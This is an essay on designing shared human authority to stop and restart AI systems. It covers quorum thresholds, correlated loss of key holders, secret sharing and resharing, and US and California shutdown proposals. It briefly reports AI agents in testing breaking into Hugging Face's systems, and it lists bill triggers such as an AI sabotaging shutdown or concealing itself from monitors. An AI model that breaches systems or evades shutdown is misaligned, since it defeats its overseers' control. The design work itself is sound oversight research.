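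That result is too optimistic to rely on, because it assumes that all fifty people are as trustworthy and well protected as the best five, and that they fail independently. Brooker thinks that independent failures are realistic only when failures are rare, and that when a large share of machines are down, they probably went down for a common reason, such as a power cut. The same is likely true of people, so the formula is least reliable at the high values of q where the size of the group matters most.

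### What the theory of quorums proves

Most theorems about quorums come from research on computers that hold copies of the same data. Naor and Wool, in *The Load, Capacity, and Availability of Quorum Systems*, define a quorum system as a collection of groups in which every two groups share at least one member. The shared member prevents conflicts because a computer that has given one user permission to change a record will refuse the next user until the first has finished. Under a t-of-n rule, every two groups of t members are sure to overlap only if t is more than half of n.

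If all members fail independently with the same probability p, the most available system in this class is a simple majority when p is below a half, and a single member who decides alone when p is above a half. Peleg and Wool (1995), in *The Availability of Crumbling Wall Quorum Systems*, also restate a symmetry theorem from their earlier work. For any system that can't be improved without giving up the overlap, including majority voting with an odd number of members, the chance of having no quorum at failure probability p plus the chance at 1 − p equals 1. A 3-of-5 rule, for example, fails 16.3% of the time at p = 0.3 and 83.7% of the time at p = 0.7.

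*Optimal availability quorum systems* (Amir and Wool, 1998) shows that when members differ in reliability, the system with the highest availability gives them unequal votes. A member who fails with probability p below a half gets a vote of log₂((1 − p)/p), and a member who fails more than half the time gets none. (If everyone fails more than half the time, the most reliable member should decide alone.) The three holders with loss probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4 would get votes of about 4.2, 3.2 and 0.6. The first holder has more than half the total, so the optimal system lets that holder act alone. This raises operability from 0.939 to 0.95 but removes the protection against misuse, which the result does not cover.

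A shutdown scheme doesn't always need overlapping quorums, because two separate groups that both order a machine to stop haven't contradicted each other. For some purposes, it can therefore be available more often than the supposed optimum. If seven holders are each lost with probability 0.6, a majority of four is available 29% of the time and a single chosen holder 40% of the time, but at least two holders are available 84% of the time. The theorems exclude a 2-of-7 rule, although it may be what a stop command needs.

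Naor and Wool also study load, the fraction of all requests that the busiest member must handle. They prove that voting systems always have a load of at least a half, and construct other systems, some based on paths through a grid, in which the load falls roughly as 1/√n. Reducing load is important for a database that answers thousands of requests a second, but it hardly matters for people who may have to stop a machine once in ten years. A plain threshold is the better choice for them because it is much easier to explain and audit.

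The theory makes several assumptions about failure that don't carry over to human holders: that members fail independently, that failures are detectable, and that failed members are eventually repaired. A dead holder doesn't come back, and the others may not know whether a silent holder is dead. The theory also assumes that a failed member stops instead of doing something wrong, which rules out compromise, and much of it assumes that the communication network never breaks. Amir and Wool's measurements contradicted several of these assumptions even for computers, since crashes were strongly correlated and one power failure took down all 14 machines. The formulas are still useful for comparing rules, but "optimal" in this literature is not advice on who should control a shutdown.

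### How many holders should be able to stop the system

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that a committee overseeing a powerful AI system should be able to shut it down or override it in at least some circumstances, in case the committee's normal ways of understanding and instructing the system break down. They suggest that some systems might require every stakeholder's consent for a shutdown, while others might let any one stakeholder order it.

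With seven holders and the values used earlier (q = 0.1 and c = 0.05), full consensus is available only 48% of the time. Under unilateral authority, a holder is almost always available, but there is a 30% chance that an adversary controls at least one of the seven and can stop the system at will. Neither extreme looks attractive for a large group, though both are closer to reasonable with two or three holders.

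The argument for unilateral authority is partly about trust. Critch and Krueger imagine two institutes, Alpha and Beta, each worried about the risks the other might take with a new technology. Alpha could give Beta some direct control over its own system in return for similar control over Beta's. They compare this to a hiring committee, which usually rejects a candidate if one member objects strongly enough, because the objection may point to a problem for the whole company. An institute that could always be outvoted would get much less reassurance from such an exchange.

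Critch and Krueger warn that holders might stop their parts of the system so often that it becomes useless and no longer worth sharing. Widespread doubt or disagreement about whether the system is working correctly could cause this even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose each of seven holders would stop the system by mistake once in ten years. If one holder is enough to stop it, the group can expect a mistaken stop about every 17 months. Requiring a second holder to agree prevents most stops caused by one holder's misjudgment. It helps less when all seven see the same misleading alarm. For that problem, Critch and Krueger suggest better tools for explaining what the system is doing and for settling disagreements about it.

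They also worry about deliberate abuse. If a society depends on an AI system, anyone who can switch it off can make threats. They therefore want this power to be held only by highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and to be revocable if abuse or a security breach comes to light. Revocation needs its own threshold, because a group that can easily remove holders could remove one who is about to order a shutdown.

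### Stopping and resuming need separate thresholds

A wrongful stop and a wrongful restart rarely do equal harm, so stopping and restarting need not require the same number of signatures. The design can let any s holders stop the system and any r holders restart it.

Suppose stopping the system requires s of the n holders and restarting it requires r. If s + r is no more than n, two groups with no member in common can issue contradictory orders. With seven holders, s = 2 and r = 5, two holders who think the system is dangerous can stop it, the other five can restart it, and this can repeat indefinitely. If s + r is more than n, there are too few holders to form two separate groups, so every stopping group and every restarting group must share at least s + r − n holders, who would have to sign both orders.

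The condition gives the s holders who stopped the system a joint veto over restarting it. The other n − s holders are fewer than the r needed to restart, so at least one of those who stopped it must change their mind. A run permission always meets the condition, because renewing it takes r signatures and stopping it takes n − r + 1 refusals, which add up to n + 1.

The drawback is that a low threshold for stopping requires a high threshold for resuming. If two of seven holders can stop the system, six must agree to restart it, and at q = 0.1 six are available only 85% of the time. A designer might accept a smaller r and handle the conflict another way, such as by making every stop last at least a week. Each permission to resume also needs a nonce or a counter, like Petrie's licences, so that nobody can reuse an old permission after a new stop.

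A compromised holder can sign both orders without changing their mind. If b holders may be compromised, an overlap of b + 1 guarantees that it includes at least one honest person, so the condition becomes s + r ≥ n + b + 1. *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems* (Malkhi, Reiter and Wool) uses a larger overlap of at least 2b + 1 for services that store data, because correct answers must outnumber false ones there. Here, one honest holder's refusal to sign both orders is enough.

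### Systems that already separate the two

HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and encryption keys for other software. It encrypts its data, and unlocking that data, or "unsealing" the vault, requires a threshold number of key shares made with Shamir's scheme. One operator with root privileges, the highest level of access, can seal it again. HashiCorp says this lets someone lock the data quickly after detecting an intrusion, and that nobody can then access it without the key shares.

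This makes stopping easier than resuming, but the condition on s + r doesn't apply, because the operator doesn't need to have a key share. The share holders could unseal Vault against the operator's wishes, and the operator could seal it again. Within one company, a manager can settle such a dispute, but rival institutions would need a written rule about whose order prevails.

Requiring a quorum to resume is also a burden in ordinary operation. Vault seals itself whenever its server restarts, and HashiCorp notes that if it runs on several servers, the holders must unseal each one separately. With a threshold of three and five servers, a power cut to all of them means entering fifteen shares. HashiCorp calls this a very manual process and recommends that most users adopt Auto Unseal, which has a secure hardware device or a cloud service do the unsealing. A company that uses it can still stop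 Vault quickly but no longer needs a human quorum to resume after a restart. An auditor of any shutdown scheme should check whether resuming has been automated in a similar way, since people who have to assemble a quorum after every routine restart will be tempted to automate the process.

Lido, a service for earning rewards on the cryptocurrency ether, also makes stopping easy but treats resuming differently. Lido's token owners govern it by voting, which takes days. Its *GateSeal* documentation describes a "panic button" that lets a committee pause important parts of the service at once. Three of the committee's six members must agree, according to Lido's *Emergency Brakes* page. Two groups of three with no members in common could each order a pause, so this isn't a quorum system in Naor and Wool's sense, but a second order does no damage.

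Resuming requires no signatures. Lido explains that the paused parts restart automatically unless the token owners vote to extend the pause. *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* sets the pause at twice the time voters need to react, plus a day. A vote takes up to five days, so the pause lasts eleven days.

Lido's rules also address Critch and Krueger's concern about holders who stop a system too often. Each GateSeal works only once and expires if nobody uses it. A proposal to extend the arrangement, *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle*, argues that a false alarm would do limited harm because it would stop only withdrawals, and only for a limited time. But replacing the GateSeal every year proved tedious. Its successor, Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, is permanent but still limits the length of each pause.

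Automatic resumption makes sense when people's money is frozen and most alarms are likely to be false. It would be dangerous if the holders had stopped an AI system because it was out of control. The system would restart if anyone prevented a vote for eleven days, or if a disaster scattered the voters for that long. A designer should copy Lido's rule only if a long wrongful stop would be worse than a wrongful restart.

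### A procedure for choosing the numbers

The following steps turn stated tolerances into a group size and two thresholds.

1. Write down the highest acceptable chance of failing to stop the system, of a wrongful stop, and of a wrongful resumption.
2. Estimate q for the conditions of an emergency, including refusals, and c for the whole time that the shares will be in use.
3. Starting with a small group, find the highest s that keeps the chance of failing to stop within its limit. It should be the highest because each increase in s makes a wrongful stop less likely.
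4. Check the chance of a wrongful stop at that s. If it is too high, add a holder and go back to step 3.
5. Find the lowest r that keeps the chance of wrongful resumption within its limit and satisfies s + r ≥ n + b + 1.
6. Check how often r holders would be available to restart the system. If the answer is unacceptable, add holders and repeat.
7. Do it all again with more pessimistic values of q and c.

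A holder's good record is weak evidence for step 2. Amir and Wool argue that a computer that has never failed may still fail, so they replace a measured failure rate of zero with a small positive number, 0.0001 in their own system. A holder's record needs a much larger correction because it contains so few observations. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For a holder who has answered all of ten drills, it gives a loss probability of 1/12, or about 8%. This estimate covers only drills, and the loss probability will probably be higher in an emergency.

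For example, let q = 0.2 and c = 0.05, with limits of 1% for failing to stop, 1% for a wrongful stop and 0.01% for a wrongful resumption. With five holders, the highest workable s is 2, and the chance of a wrongful stop is 2.3%, which is too high. A sixth holder raises it to 3.3%, because s has to stay at 2 and there is one more person to compromise, but seven holders are enough to meet all three limits.

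| Threshold (of 7) | Too few holders available | Enough holders compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.47% | 0.38% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 0.019% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 0.0006% |
| 6 | 42.3% | 0.00001% |

A stop threshold of 3 meets both limits for stopping. A resume threshold of 4 is too low, because 0.019% is over the limit and 3 + 4 is not more than 7, so r has to be 5. The holders then have a 15% chance of being unable to restart the system during the emergency. They can probably accept this, because a restart can usually wait until people are back in contact.

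This design assumes b = 0, although there is a 30% chance that at least one of the seven holders is compromised. Suppose three holders stop the system, and the other four honestly disagree and sign to restart it. An adversary who has the key of one of the three can add the fifth signature and restart the system. The misuse column omits this case because it covers only attacks in which the adversary obtains every signature dishonestly. Guarding against it requires r = 6, but at least six of the seven holders are available only 85% of the time, even at q = 0.1. A design with nine holders, s = 4 and r = 7 meets all three limits, tolerates one compromised holder in the overlap, and can restart the system 95% of the time at q = 0.1.

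The result is sensitive to q. If the true value is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the 3-of-7 stop command fails 9.6% of the time, about twenty times as often as planned. Meeting the original limits for stopping would then require at least thirteen holders, with s = 4. The resume threshold would be at least 10. At least ten of the thirteen holders would be available only 17% of the time during the emergency, compared with 97% once q had fallen back to 0.1.

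## Choose holders who will not be lost together

The formulas for choosing n and t assume that key holders are lost independently. But an event that creates an urgent need to stop an AI system, such as a war or a large cyberattack, could also remove several key holders within the same hour. The designer therefore has to decide who the holders should be, as well as how many to have.

### What removes several holders at once

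A war or an earthquake can cut off everyone in one region. An epidemic can close borders that holders need to cross, as Covid-19 did for the people who travel to use the internet's root keys. A court order or a new law can forbid every holder in a country from signing, and honest holders will obey it. An adversary who has found a way to jail, bribe or deceive one holder will probably try it on the rest.

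Holders on different continents may still lose their keys together if they all use the same device. In 2017, researchers found that a widely used family of Infineon security chips generated weak keys, which let an attacker work out some private keys from the public ones. Estonia, whose identity cards used the chip, suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards. If every holder of a shutdown capability had kept their key on such a card, the flaw would have exposed every key, and the suspension would then have disabled them all.

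Refusals can have a common cause too. If one office briefs all the holders, or they all ask the same AI model whether an alarm is genuine, one wrong answer may persuade most of them not to sign. This is especially dangerous if that model is the one they might have to stop.

An auditor can look for shared causes without estimating any probabilities:

1. List the holders in a table, with columns for country, employer, device model, phone network and anything else that could fail.
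2. In each column, find the largest group with the same entry, and call its size m.
3. Check that n − m is at least t, so that the others can still act if the whole group disappears.
4. Check that m is less than t, so that an adversary who controls the whole group can't act alone.

Under a 5-of-9 rule, both checks pass as long as no more than four holders have any one thing in common. Nine holders spread evenly over three countries pass on nationality, but they fail on hardware if six of them use the same model of security key. The table also needs a column for where each holder will be on a given day, because an annual meeting puts all nine in one building.

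### The beta factor

Reliability engineers faced this problem in nuclear plants, where a single flood or maintenance error could disable, for example, all three pumps in a safety system. In 1975, Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed a simple model that divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable every component at once. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that are of the second kind.

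For key holders, suppose that each has a total loss probability of q. A common event then removes everyone with probability βq. If no such event happens, each holder is lost independently with probability q′ = (1 − β)q / (1 − βq), which keeps the total at q. The chance of having no quorum is

βq + (1 − βq) × F(q′)

where F(q′) is the chance of having no quorum when holders are lost independently with probability q′, from the formula used to choose the thresholds. With q = 0.1, the results are:

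| Rule | No quorum if β = 0 | No quorum if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 1.6% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 1.1% |
| 8-of-15 | 0.003% | 1.0% |

If holders are lost independently, going from five to fifteen makes failure about 250 times less likely. If only a tenth of each holder's risk is shared, the same expansion cuts the chance of failure by less than half. Adding holders can't bring that chance below the shared risk, βq, which is 1% here, so beyond about nine holders the designer gains more by reducing β.

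β is hard to estimate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist that gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, based on factors such as physical separation and diversity of design. No comparable checklist exists for people, so a designer should try several values to see whether the choice of rule changes. These should include values well above 10%, which a committee drawn from one profession in one city might have.

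### Nine holders in three regions

The basic model overstates the danger of events that affect only some of the holders. Suppose the nine holders live in three regions, three in each, and every region has a 5% chance each year of an event that removes all three of its holders. These events are independent across regions, and nobody replaces lost holders during the year. Each holder's total risk is still 10% a year, so half of it now comes from regional events.

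If all nine losses were independent, the chance of ending a year without a quorum under a 5-of-9 rule would be 0.09%. With regional events it is 1.2%, about fourteen times as high. In 0.73% of years, at least two regions disappear, which leaves three holders at most. In another 0.49%, one region disappears and individual accidents remove at least two of the other six holders. Better health care or more careful key storage would reduce only the 0.49% figure.

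A flat rule counts all nine holders alike, while a nested rule sets one threshold for holders within each region and another for the number of regions. Here, the nested rule requires signatures from at least two of the three holders in at least two of the three regions, so the smallest quorum has four members.

Shamir's scheme can produce this rule if the dealer applies it twice. In the earlier toy example, the secret was 5 and the three shares were 8, 11 and 14, modulo 17. If each share belongs to a region, the dealer can split the first region's 8 with a new line, g(x) = 8 + 2x, and give its three holders 10, 12 and 14. Any two of them can recover the 8, which does not reveal the secret without a share from another region. A multisignature scheme doesn't need this splitting, because the machine can store the nine public keys in three groups and check signatures against the rule.

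Four losses block the nested rule if two fall in one region and two in another, which happens in 27 of the 126 ways to lose four of the nine holders. But the rule survives some five-holder losses that would defeat a flat 5-of-9 rule. If one region loses all its holders and each of the others loses one, the remaining four are two pairs and can still act. This is true of 27 of the 126 ways to lose five holders.

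A flat 4-of-9 rule requires the same minimum number of signatures as the nested rule and survives any five losses. However, it lets one whole region act with a single outsider, which the nested rule forbids. The last column below covers the case where a government has seized all three shares in its region and each of the other six has a 5% chance of compromise.

| Rule | No quorum, independent losses | No quorum, regional events | Misuse after one region's shares are seized |
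|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 4-of-9 | 0.006% | 0.76% | 26% |
| Flat 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Nested | 0.23% | 0.96% | 1.4% |

Regional events greatly reduce the flat rules' advantage in availability. The nested rule can never be available more often than flat 4-of-9, because every nested quorum contains at least four people. But with regional events the gap is small, and the nested rule protects much better against a hostile government.

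The nested rule is weaker against an adversary who can choose which holders to remove. Preventing a shutdown requires removing six holders under the flat 4-of-9 rule and five under 5-of-9, but only four under the nested rule. A designer might therefore use a flat rule for stopping, when a blocked order is the greater danger, and a nested one for resuming. If the same nested rule governs both stopping and resuming, any two quorums share at least one holder, because they must overlap in a region and in a person within it. Under flat 4-of-9, two separate groups of four could give contradictory orders.

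### Weighted and hierarchical shares

Holders can also be given different weights. A trusted institution with three shares, like the company president in Shamir's example, counts as three people. But a single accident there destroys all three shares, so the institution appears in the auditor's table as a group of three.

A hierarchical rule requires some of the signatures to come from a particular class of holder. Tamir Tassa, a computer scientist, published a method for this in the 2000s that uses derivatives of Shamir's polynomial. Suppose that an order needs three holders, including at least one senior one. The dealer picks

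f(x) = a + bx + cx²

with the secret a, and gives each senior holder a value of f. Each junior holder gets a value of the derivative, f′(x) = b + 2cx, which doesn't contain a. Any number of juniors can work out b and c but learn nothing about the secret, while one senior and two juniors can find all three numbers.

Unlike in the ordinary scheme, the numbering of holders matters here. If the seniors are numbers 1 and 3 and a junior is number 2, they can't recover the secret together, although the rule entitles them to. The seniors' values differ by f(3) − f(1) = 2b + 8c, which is twice the junior's value, f′(2) = b + 4c, so the junior adds no new information. Tassa showed how to assign numbers that avoid this problem. An auditor should still test every type of quorum, because a faulty assignment could go unnoticed until an emergency leaves only a group that can't recover the secret.

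Hierarchy can also make losing the shutdown capability more likely. If there are two senior holders and each has an independent 10% chance of being lost, there is a 1% chance that both are lost, and the juniors then cannot act however many remain. The chance is higher if the two seniors work in the same building. A class whose participation is required should be large and dispersed, or the rule should instead only prevent any one class from acting alone, as the nested rule does for regions.

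### Offices, institutions and individuals

A share can belong to a named person or to whoever holds an office. An office usually has a deputy and a duty roster, so someone can take over if the official dies. But the successor also needs the device that stores the share and the passcode to it, and a retired official may still have both. The office's handover procedure should therefore include transferring the share and disabling the old copy.

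Whether the holders should be states, firms or private individuals depends partly on how each could be lost. A state can staff and guard a control room all night, but one decision by its government can stop every holder it employs from acting. Firms can go bankrupt, and a merger can put two firms' key shares under one owner. An individual may be freer to resist pressure from an employer or a government, but probably has no guards and can't be available at all hours. The company that runs the AI system needs a role in carrying out a stop, but it has a financial interest in refusing one, so it shouldn't hold enough key shares to block an order.

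Mixing the types helps, provided that no type is big enough to act alone or block the others. A 5-of-9 rule meets this condition if the holders are three public offices, three independent institutions and three private individuals. The auditor's table has to cover real dependence as well as formal labels. For example, an institute that gets 80% of its money from a government belongs in that government's group.

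Publishing the holders' names makes them easier to find, both for colleagues and for adversaries. If the names are secret, a holder's death may go unnoticed until a signature fails to arrive. Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether one person holds several keys or whether all the holders use the same lawyer. One compromise is to name the offices or institutions that hold keys but not the individuals on duty. Another is to keep each holder's identity secret but give two people in different places a way to reach the holder. These contacts don't need to know what the holder's role is, but an adversary who identifies them could use them to find the holder.

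Using several device models makes it more likely that some devices will fail, but much less likely that all of them will. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of a fatal flaw. If all nine holders use one model, there is a 2% chance of losing all nine. If three holders use each of three models and flaws are independent, the chance that at least one model is flawed rises to 5.9%, but losing one model still leaves six holders, enough for a 5-of-9 rule. The chance that two or more models are flawed, which would block shutdown, is 0.12%. The auditor should ask whose chip is inside each device, because two brands may use the same one.

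The holders' means of communication shouldn't all fail together either. Two phone companies may rent space on one cable, and a satellite phone is a poor backup if every holder's account is with the same operator. Communication also shouldn't depend on the AI system that the holders may want to stop, or on a data center that a shutdown would turn off.

### Who could give the order under US proposals

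Most of the laws that US politicians proposed in 2026 give an official the authority to order a shutdown and make a company carry it out, rather than dividing the power among key holders. An auditor needs to know who can act if the named official can't. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, warns that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown.

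The main federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The Secretary would have to act through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

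The order then goes to the company. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get neither a universal switch nor direct access to developers' servers. An order therefore needs at least the Secretary, the Director and the company, in effect a 3-of-3 rule. If each is available and willing 90% of the time, the order gets through 73% of the time. If it also cannot proceed without the two consultations, the figure is 59%. The four officials all work in or near Washington, so one attack could remove several of them.

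The bill names no alternate for the Secretary. Existing law provides successors, starting with the Deputy Secretary and then the Under Secretary for Management, but that doesn't guarantee that a successor's emergency order would be valid. In August 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that Chad Wolf was serving invalidly as acting Secretary of Homeland Security because the wrong official had taken over after an earlier resignation. The department disagreed, and several federal judges ruled against it. An AI company could raise the same objection to resist a shutdown, but the bill's penalty of up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order gives it a reason to comply first and challenge the order afterwards.

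The text is clearer about what happens if the Secretary doesn't respond after an order is issued. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. So if the Secretary is absent, the system stays off. That is the right default if the order was justified, but a mistaken order could keep the system off until a court acts.

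If the company can't or won't act, the government needs somebody else who can. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, call whoever has technical control of a shutdown mechanism its "intervention owner". The owner may not be the developer, since people can also intervene at the level of chips, data centers or networks. They advise policymakers to ask who owns each mechanism and how to contact that owner. A list of these owners, with a legal power to direct them, would give the federal scheme the alternate it lacks at its last step.

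Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that this kind of power would work. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use it immediately against cyber intrusions, and more likely to use it wrongly. The number of people an order has to pass through supports his doubt about speed. That doubt is a weaker argument against the bill's other requirement, that companies build the switch, because a company can use its own switch without waiting for Washington.

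H.R. 9917, Representative Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill, might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to third parties. On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a bill from Representative Kean among the proposals to require kill switches.

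### California as a second authority

California could provide a second source of orders, but it doesn't yet have the power to issue them. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but it didn't require anyone to install a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required some developers to maintain a full shutdown capability.

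The resulting recommendations would let state officials order an immediate shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says this power is for cases where companies refuse to contain a system themselves. Unlike the federal bill, which requires an incident first, the proposal would allow an order on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect before any court review, use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and end once the imminent danger had passed. The legislature would have to enact all of this, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with it to put "real shutdown authority into law".

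A statute that refers only to "state officials" is too vague for an emergency. It should name the official who gives the order, at least two successors in different cities, and someone who can lift the order if all three are missing. Otherwise, a system could stay off long after the danger has passed because nobody has clear authority to restart it.

A separate proposal would give the power to a group. *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (Attorney General of California, 2026) summarizes a proposed ballot measure to create an AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm. Seven members are harder to eliminate than one official, but a commission can lose its quorum without any disaster if nobody fills its empty seats. The US Merit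 Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had no quorum for over five years from January 2017 because its empty seats were not filled.

Having both a federal and a state authority would help less than it seems, because both would send their orders to the same company. Suppose each government can issue an order 90% of the time, and the company carries it out 90% of the time. An order is then issued and carried out 81% of the time with one government and 89% of the time with two. Adding more governments can't raise the figure above 90%, just as adding more holders can't reduce the risk below βq. A second government also increases the chance of a wrongful stop.

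Congress might also remove the second authority. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as introduced, would prevent states from adding significant duties for AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Emergency shutdown isn't on that list, but a state that doesn't hear about incidents can hardly order a shutdown in time. According to a later summary from one of the bill's sponsors, the bill would preserve state laws that give more protection.

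### An off switch shared between states

Proposals for an international switch name more than one holder but leave much the same gap. Buterin's proposal requires all three international bodies to sign a weekly permission, and no other body can sign for a missing one. Aarne and Petrie's proposal lets a smaller number of states extend the current rules when the full group can't agree on new ones, which keeps the chips running but doesn't replace a lost state.

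A state rarely disappears, but it may become unclear who can sign for it. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the junta and the ambassador appointed by the ousted government both claimed the country's seat at the United Nations. Diplomats can postpone such a dispute for years, but a chip will accept a valid signature from whichever side has the key. The other states therefore need to agree in advance how they would recognize a successor government and who may disable the old key.

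Each state can reduce its own risk by dividing its share among three of its offices under a 2-of-3 rule. This is the nested arrangement again, with states in place of regions. On the figures used above, the switch has a 16% chance of being unusable if all three states must sign, but only a 0.96% chance if any two are enough. Under the two-state rule, however, each state must accept that the other two can overrule it.

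Stopping and resuming can have different rules here too. If any two of the three states can order a stop, all three must agree before the system resumes, to guard against one state that would sign contradictory orders. There is then a 16% chance that the system stays off because a state can't sign.

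## Replace lost holders while a quorum still exists

Some holders will die, retire or lose their keys, however carefully a designer chooses them. While a quorum remains, its members can replace them by resharing the secret among new holders without reassembling it. The public key stays the same, so nothing in the machine has to change.

Two shortcuts for replacing holders can expose the secret. One is to recover the secret from enough shares on a single computer and deal it out again. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* (Wong, Wang and Wing) rejects this because anyone who has broken into that computer gets the secret. The other is for each departing holder to give their card to a successor. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) shows how this can fail. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an adversary copies the cards of holders 1 and 2 before a handover,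 then the cards of the people who replaced holders 2 and 3. The adversary never controlled more than two holders at once, but now has the three shares needed to recover the secret. An office that passes its card from one official to the next has the same weakness, so a change of official is a good time to reshare.

### The resharing algorithm

Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, described a protocol for moving a secret from one group to another. For Shamir's scheme, going from a t-of-n rule to a t′-of-n′ rule works like this:

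1. The group picks t working holders to take part, and agrees on the new holders and the new threshold t′.
2. Each participating holder i treats their own share, sᵢ, as a secret. They pick a random polynomial pᵢ of degree t′ − 1 whose value at zero is sᵢ.
3. Holder i privately sends each new holder j the piece pᵢ(j).
4. Each new holder j multiplies the piece from each old holder i by that holder's Lagrange weight, bᵢ, and adds up the results. The total is j's new share.
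5. The old holders erase their shares and all the pieces.

The Lagrange weights are the ones that would recover the secret from the old shares. They depend on which old holders took part, so the new holders need to know who did, as *DMM* (2024) notes.

Take the 2-of-3 example again, with the secret 5, the shares 8, 11 and 14, and all arithmetic modulo 17. Holder 2 has died, and holders 1 and 3 want to move to a 3-of-5 rule with five new holders, A to E, at the points 1 to 5. The new threshold is three, so each of them needs a polynomial of degree two:

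p₁(x) = 8 + x + x²

p₃(x) = 14 + 6x + x²

The weights for holders 1 and 3 are 10 and 8, as before.

| New holder | Piece from holder 1 | Piece from holder 3 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 13 |
| B | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| D | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 14 |

For example, A computes 10 × 10 + 8 × 4 = 132, which is 13 modulo 17. If A, B and C later combine their shares, they use the weights 3, −3 and 1 and get 3 × 13 − 3 × 6 + 1 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17.

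This works because the new shares all lie on the polynomial 10p₁(x) + 8p₃(x), which is 5 + 7x + x², though nobody ever writes it down. Its value at zero is 10 × 8 + 8 × 14, the same sum that would recover the secret from the old shares. In general, the new polynomial's value at zero is the sum of bᵢsᵢ, which is the old secret for any n′ and t′. The public key depends only on the secret, so it doesn't change either.

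Wong and colleagues prove that t − 1 old shares and t′ − 1 new ones together don't determine the secret. In the example, an adversary with one old share and two new ones would still know nothing about the secret, 5.

The protocol takes t × n′ private messages. *DMM*, a paper on training AI models on data from many devices, replaces it with a more efficient method because its committees are large. Moving a 4-of-7 scheme to seven new holders takes 28 messages, so the simple version is good enough.

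In a recent variant, *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026), each old holder multiplies their share by its weight before splitting it, so the new holders only have to add. In the example, holder 1 would split 12 and holder 3 would split 10, and 12 + 10 = 22 again leaves 5. But the old holders have to know who is taking part before they start. If one of them drops out halfway, the weights are wrong and the others must split their shares again. The 1997 version seems better for people who may be hard to reach, because five or six old holders can send pieces and the new holders can choose any t of them at the end.

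### Checking the pieces

One faulty holder can ruin the result. Suppose holder 3 splits the number 2 instead of 14. The pieces are still consistent with each other, and the five new holders get shares that look normal, but the secret behind them is now 10 × 8 + 8 × 2 = 96, which leaves 11. The machine will reject every order they sign. If the old holders have already erased their shares, the capability is gone, and the new holders may not find out until they need it.

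Wong and colleagues found that Desmedt and Jajodia's protocol couldn't detect this, because it assumed that each old holder was splitting their own share. Their repair adds two checks, both using a public number g from a group like the one in the signature example. In such a group, at realistic sizes, a power of g doesn't reveal the exponent.

The first check is a method of Paul Feldman's. Each old holder publishes g raised to the power of each coefficient of their polynomial. Holder 1 publishes g⁸, g¹ and g¹. New holder C, who received the piece 3, checks that

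g³ = g⁸ × (g¹)³ × (g¹)⁹

The right side is g²⁰, and exponents are taken modulo 17, so the two sides match. This check catches an old holder who sends someone a piece that is inconsistent with the others.

It doesn't catch a holder who consistently splits the wrong number, so the second check compares the published values with the secret. The new holders already have g⁸ and g¹⁴ from the first check, and compute

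(g⁸)¹⁰ × (g¹⁴)⁸ = g¹⁹² = g⁵

If holder 3 had split a 2, the result would have been g¹¹. In many signature schemes, g⁵ is the public key, so the new holders can compare the result with the key stored in the machine.

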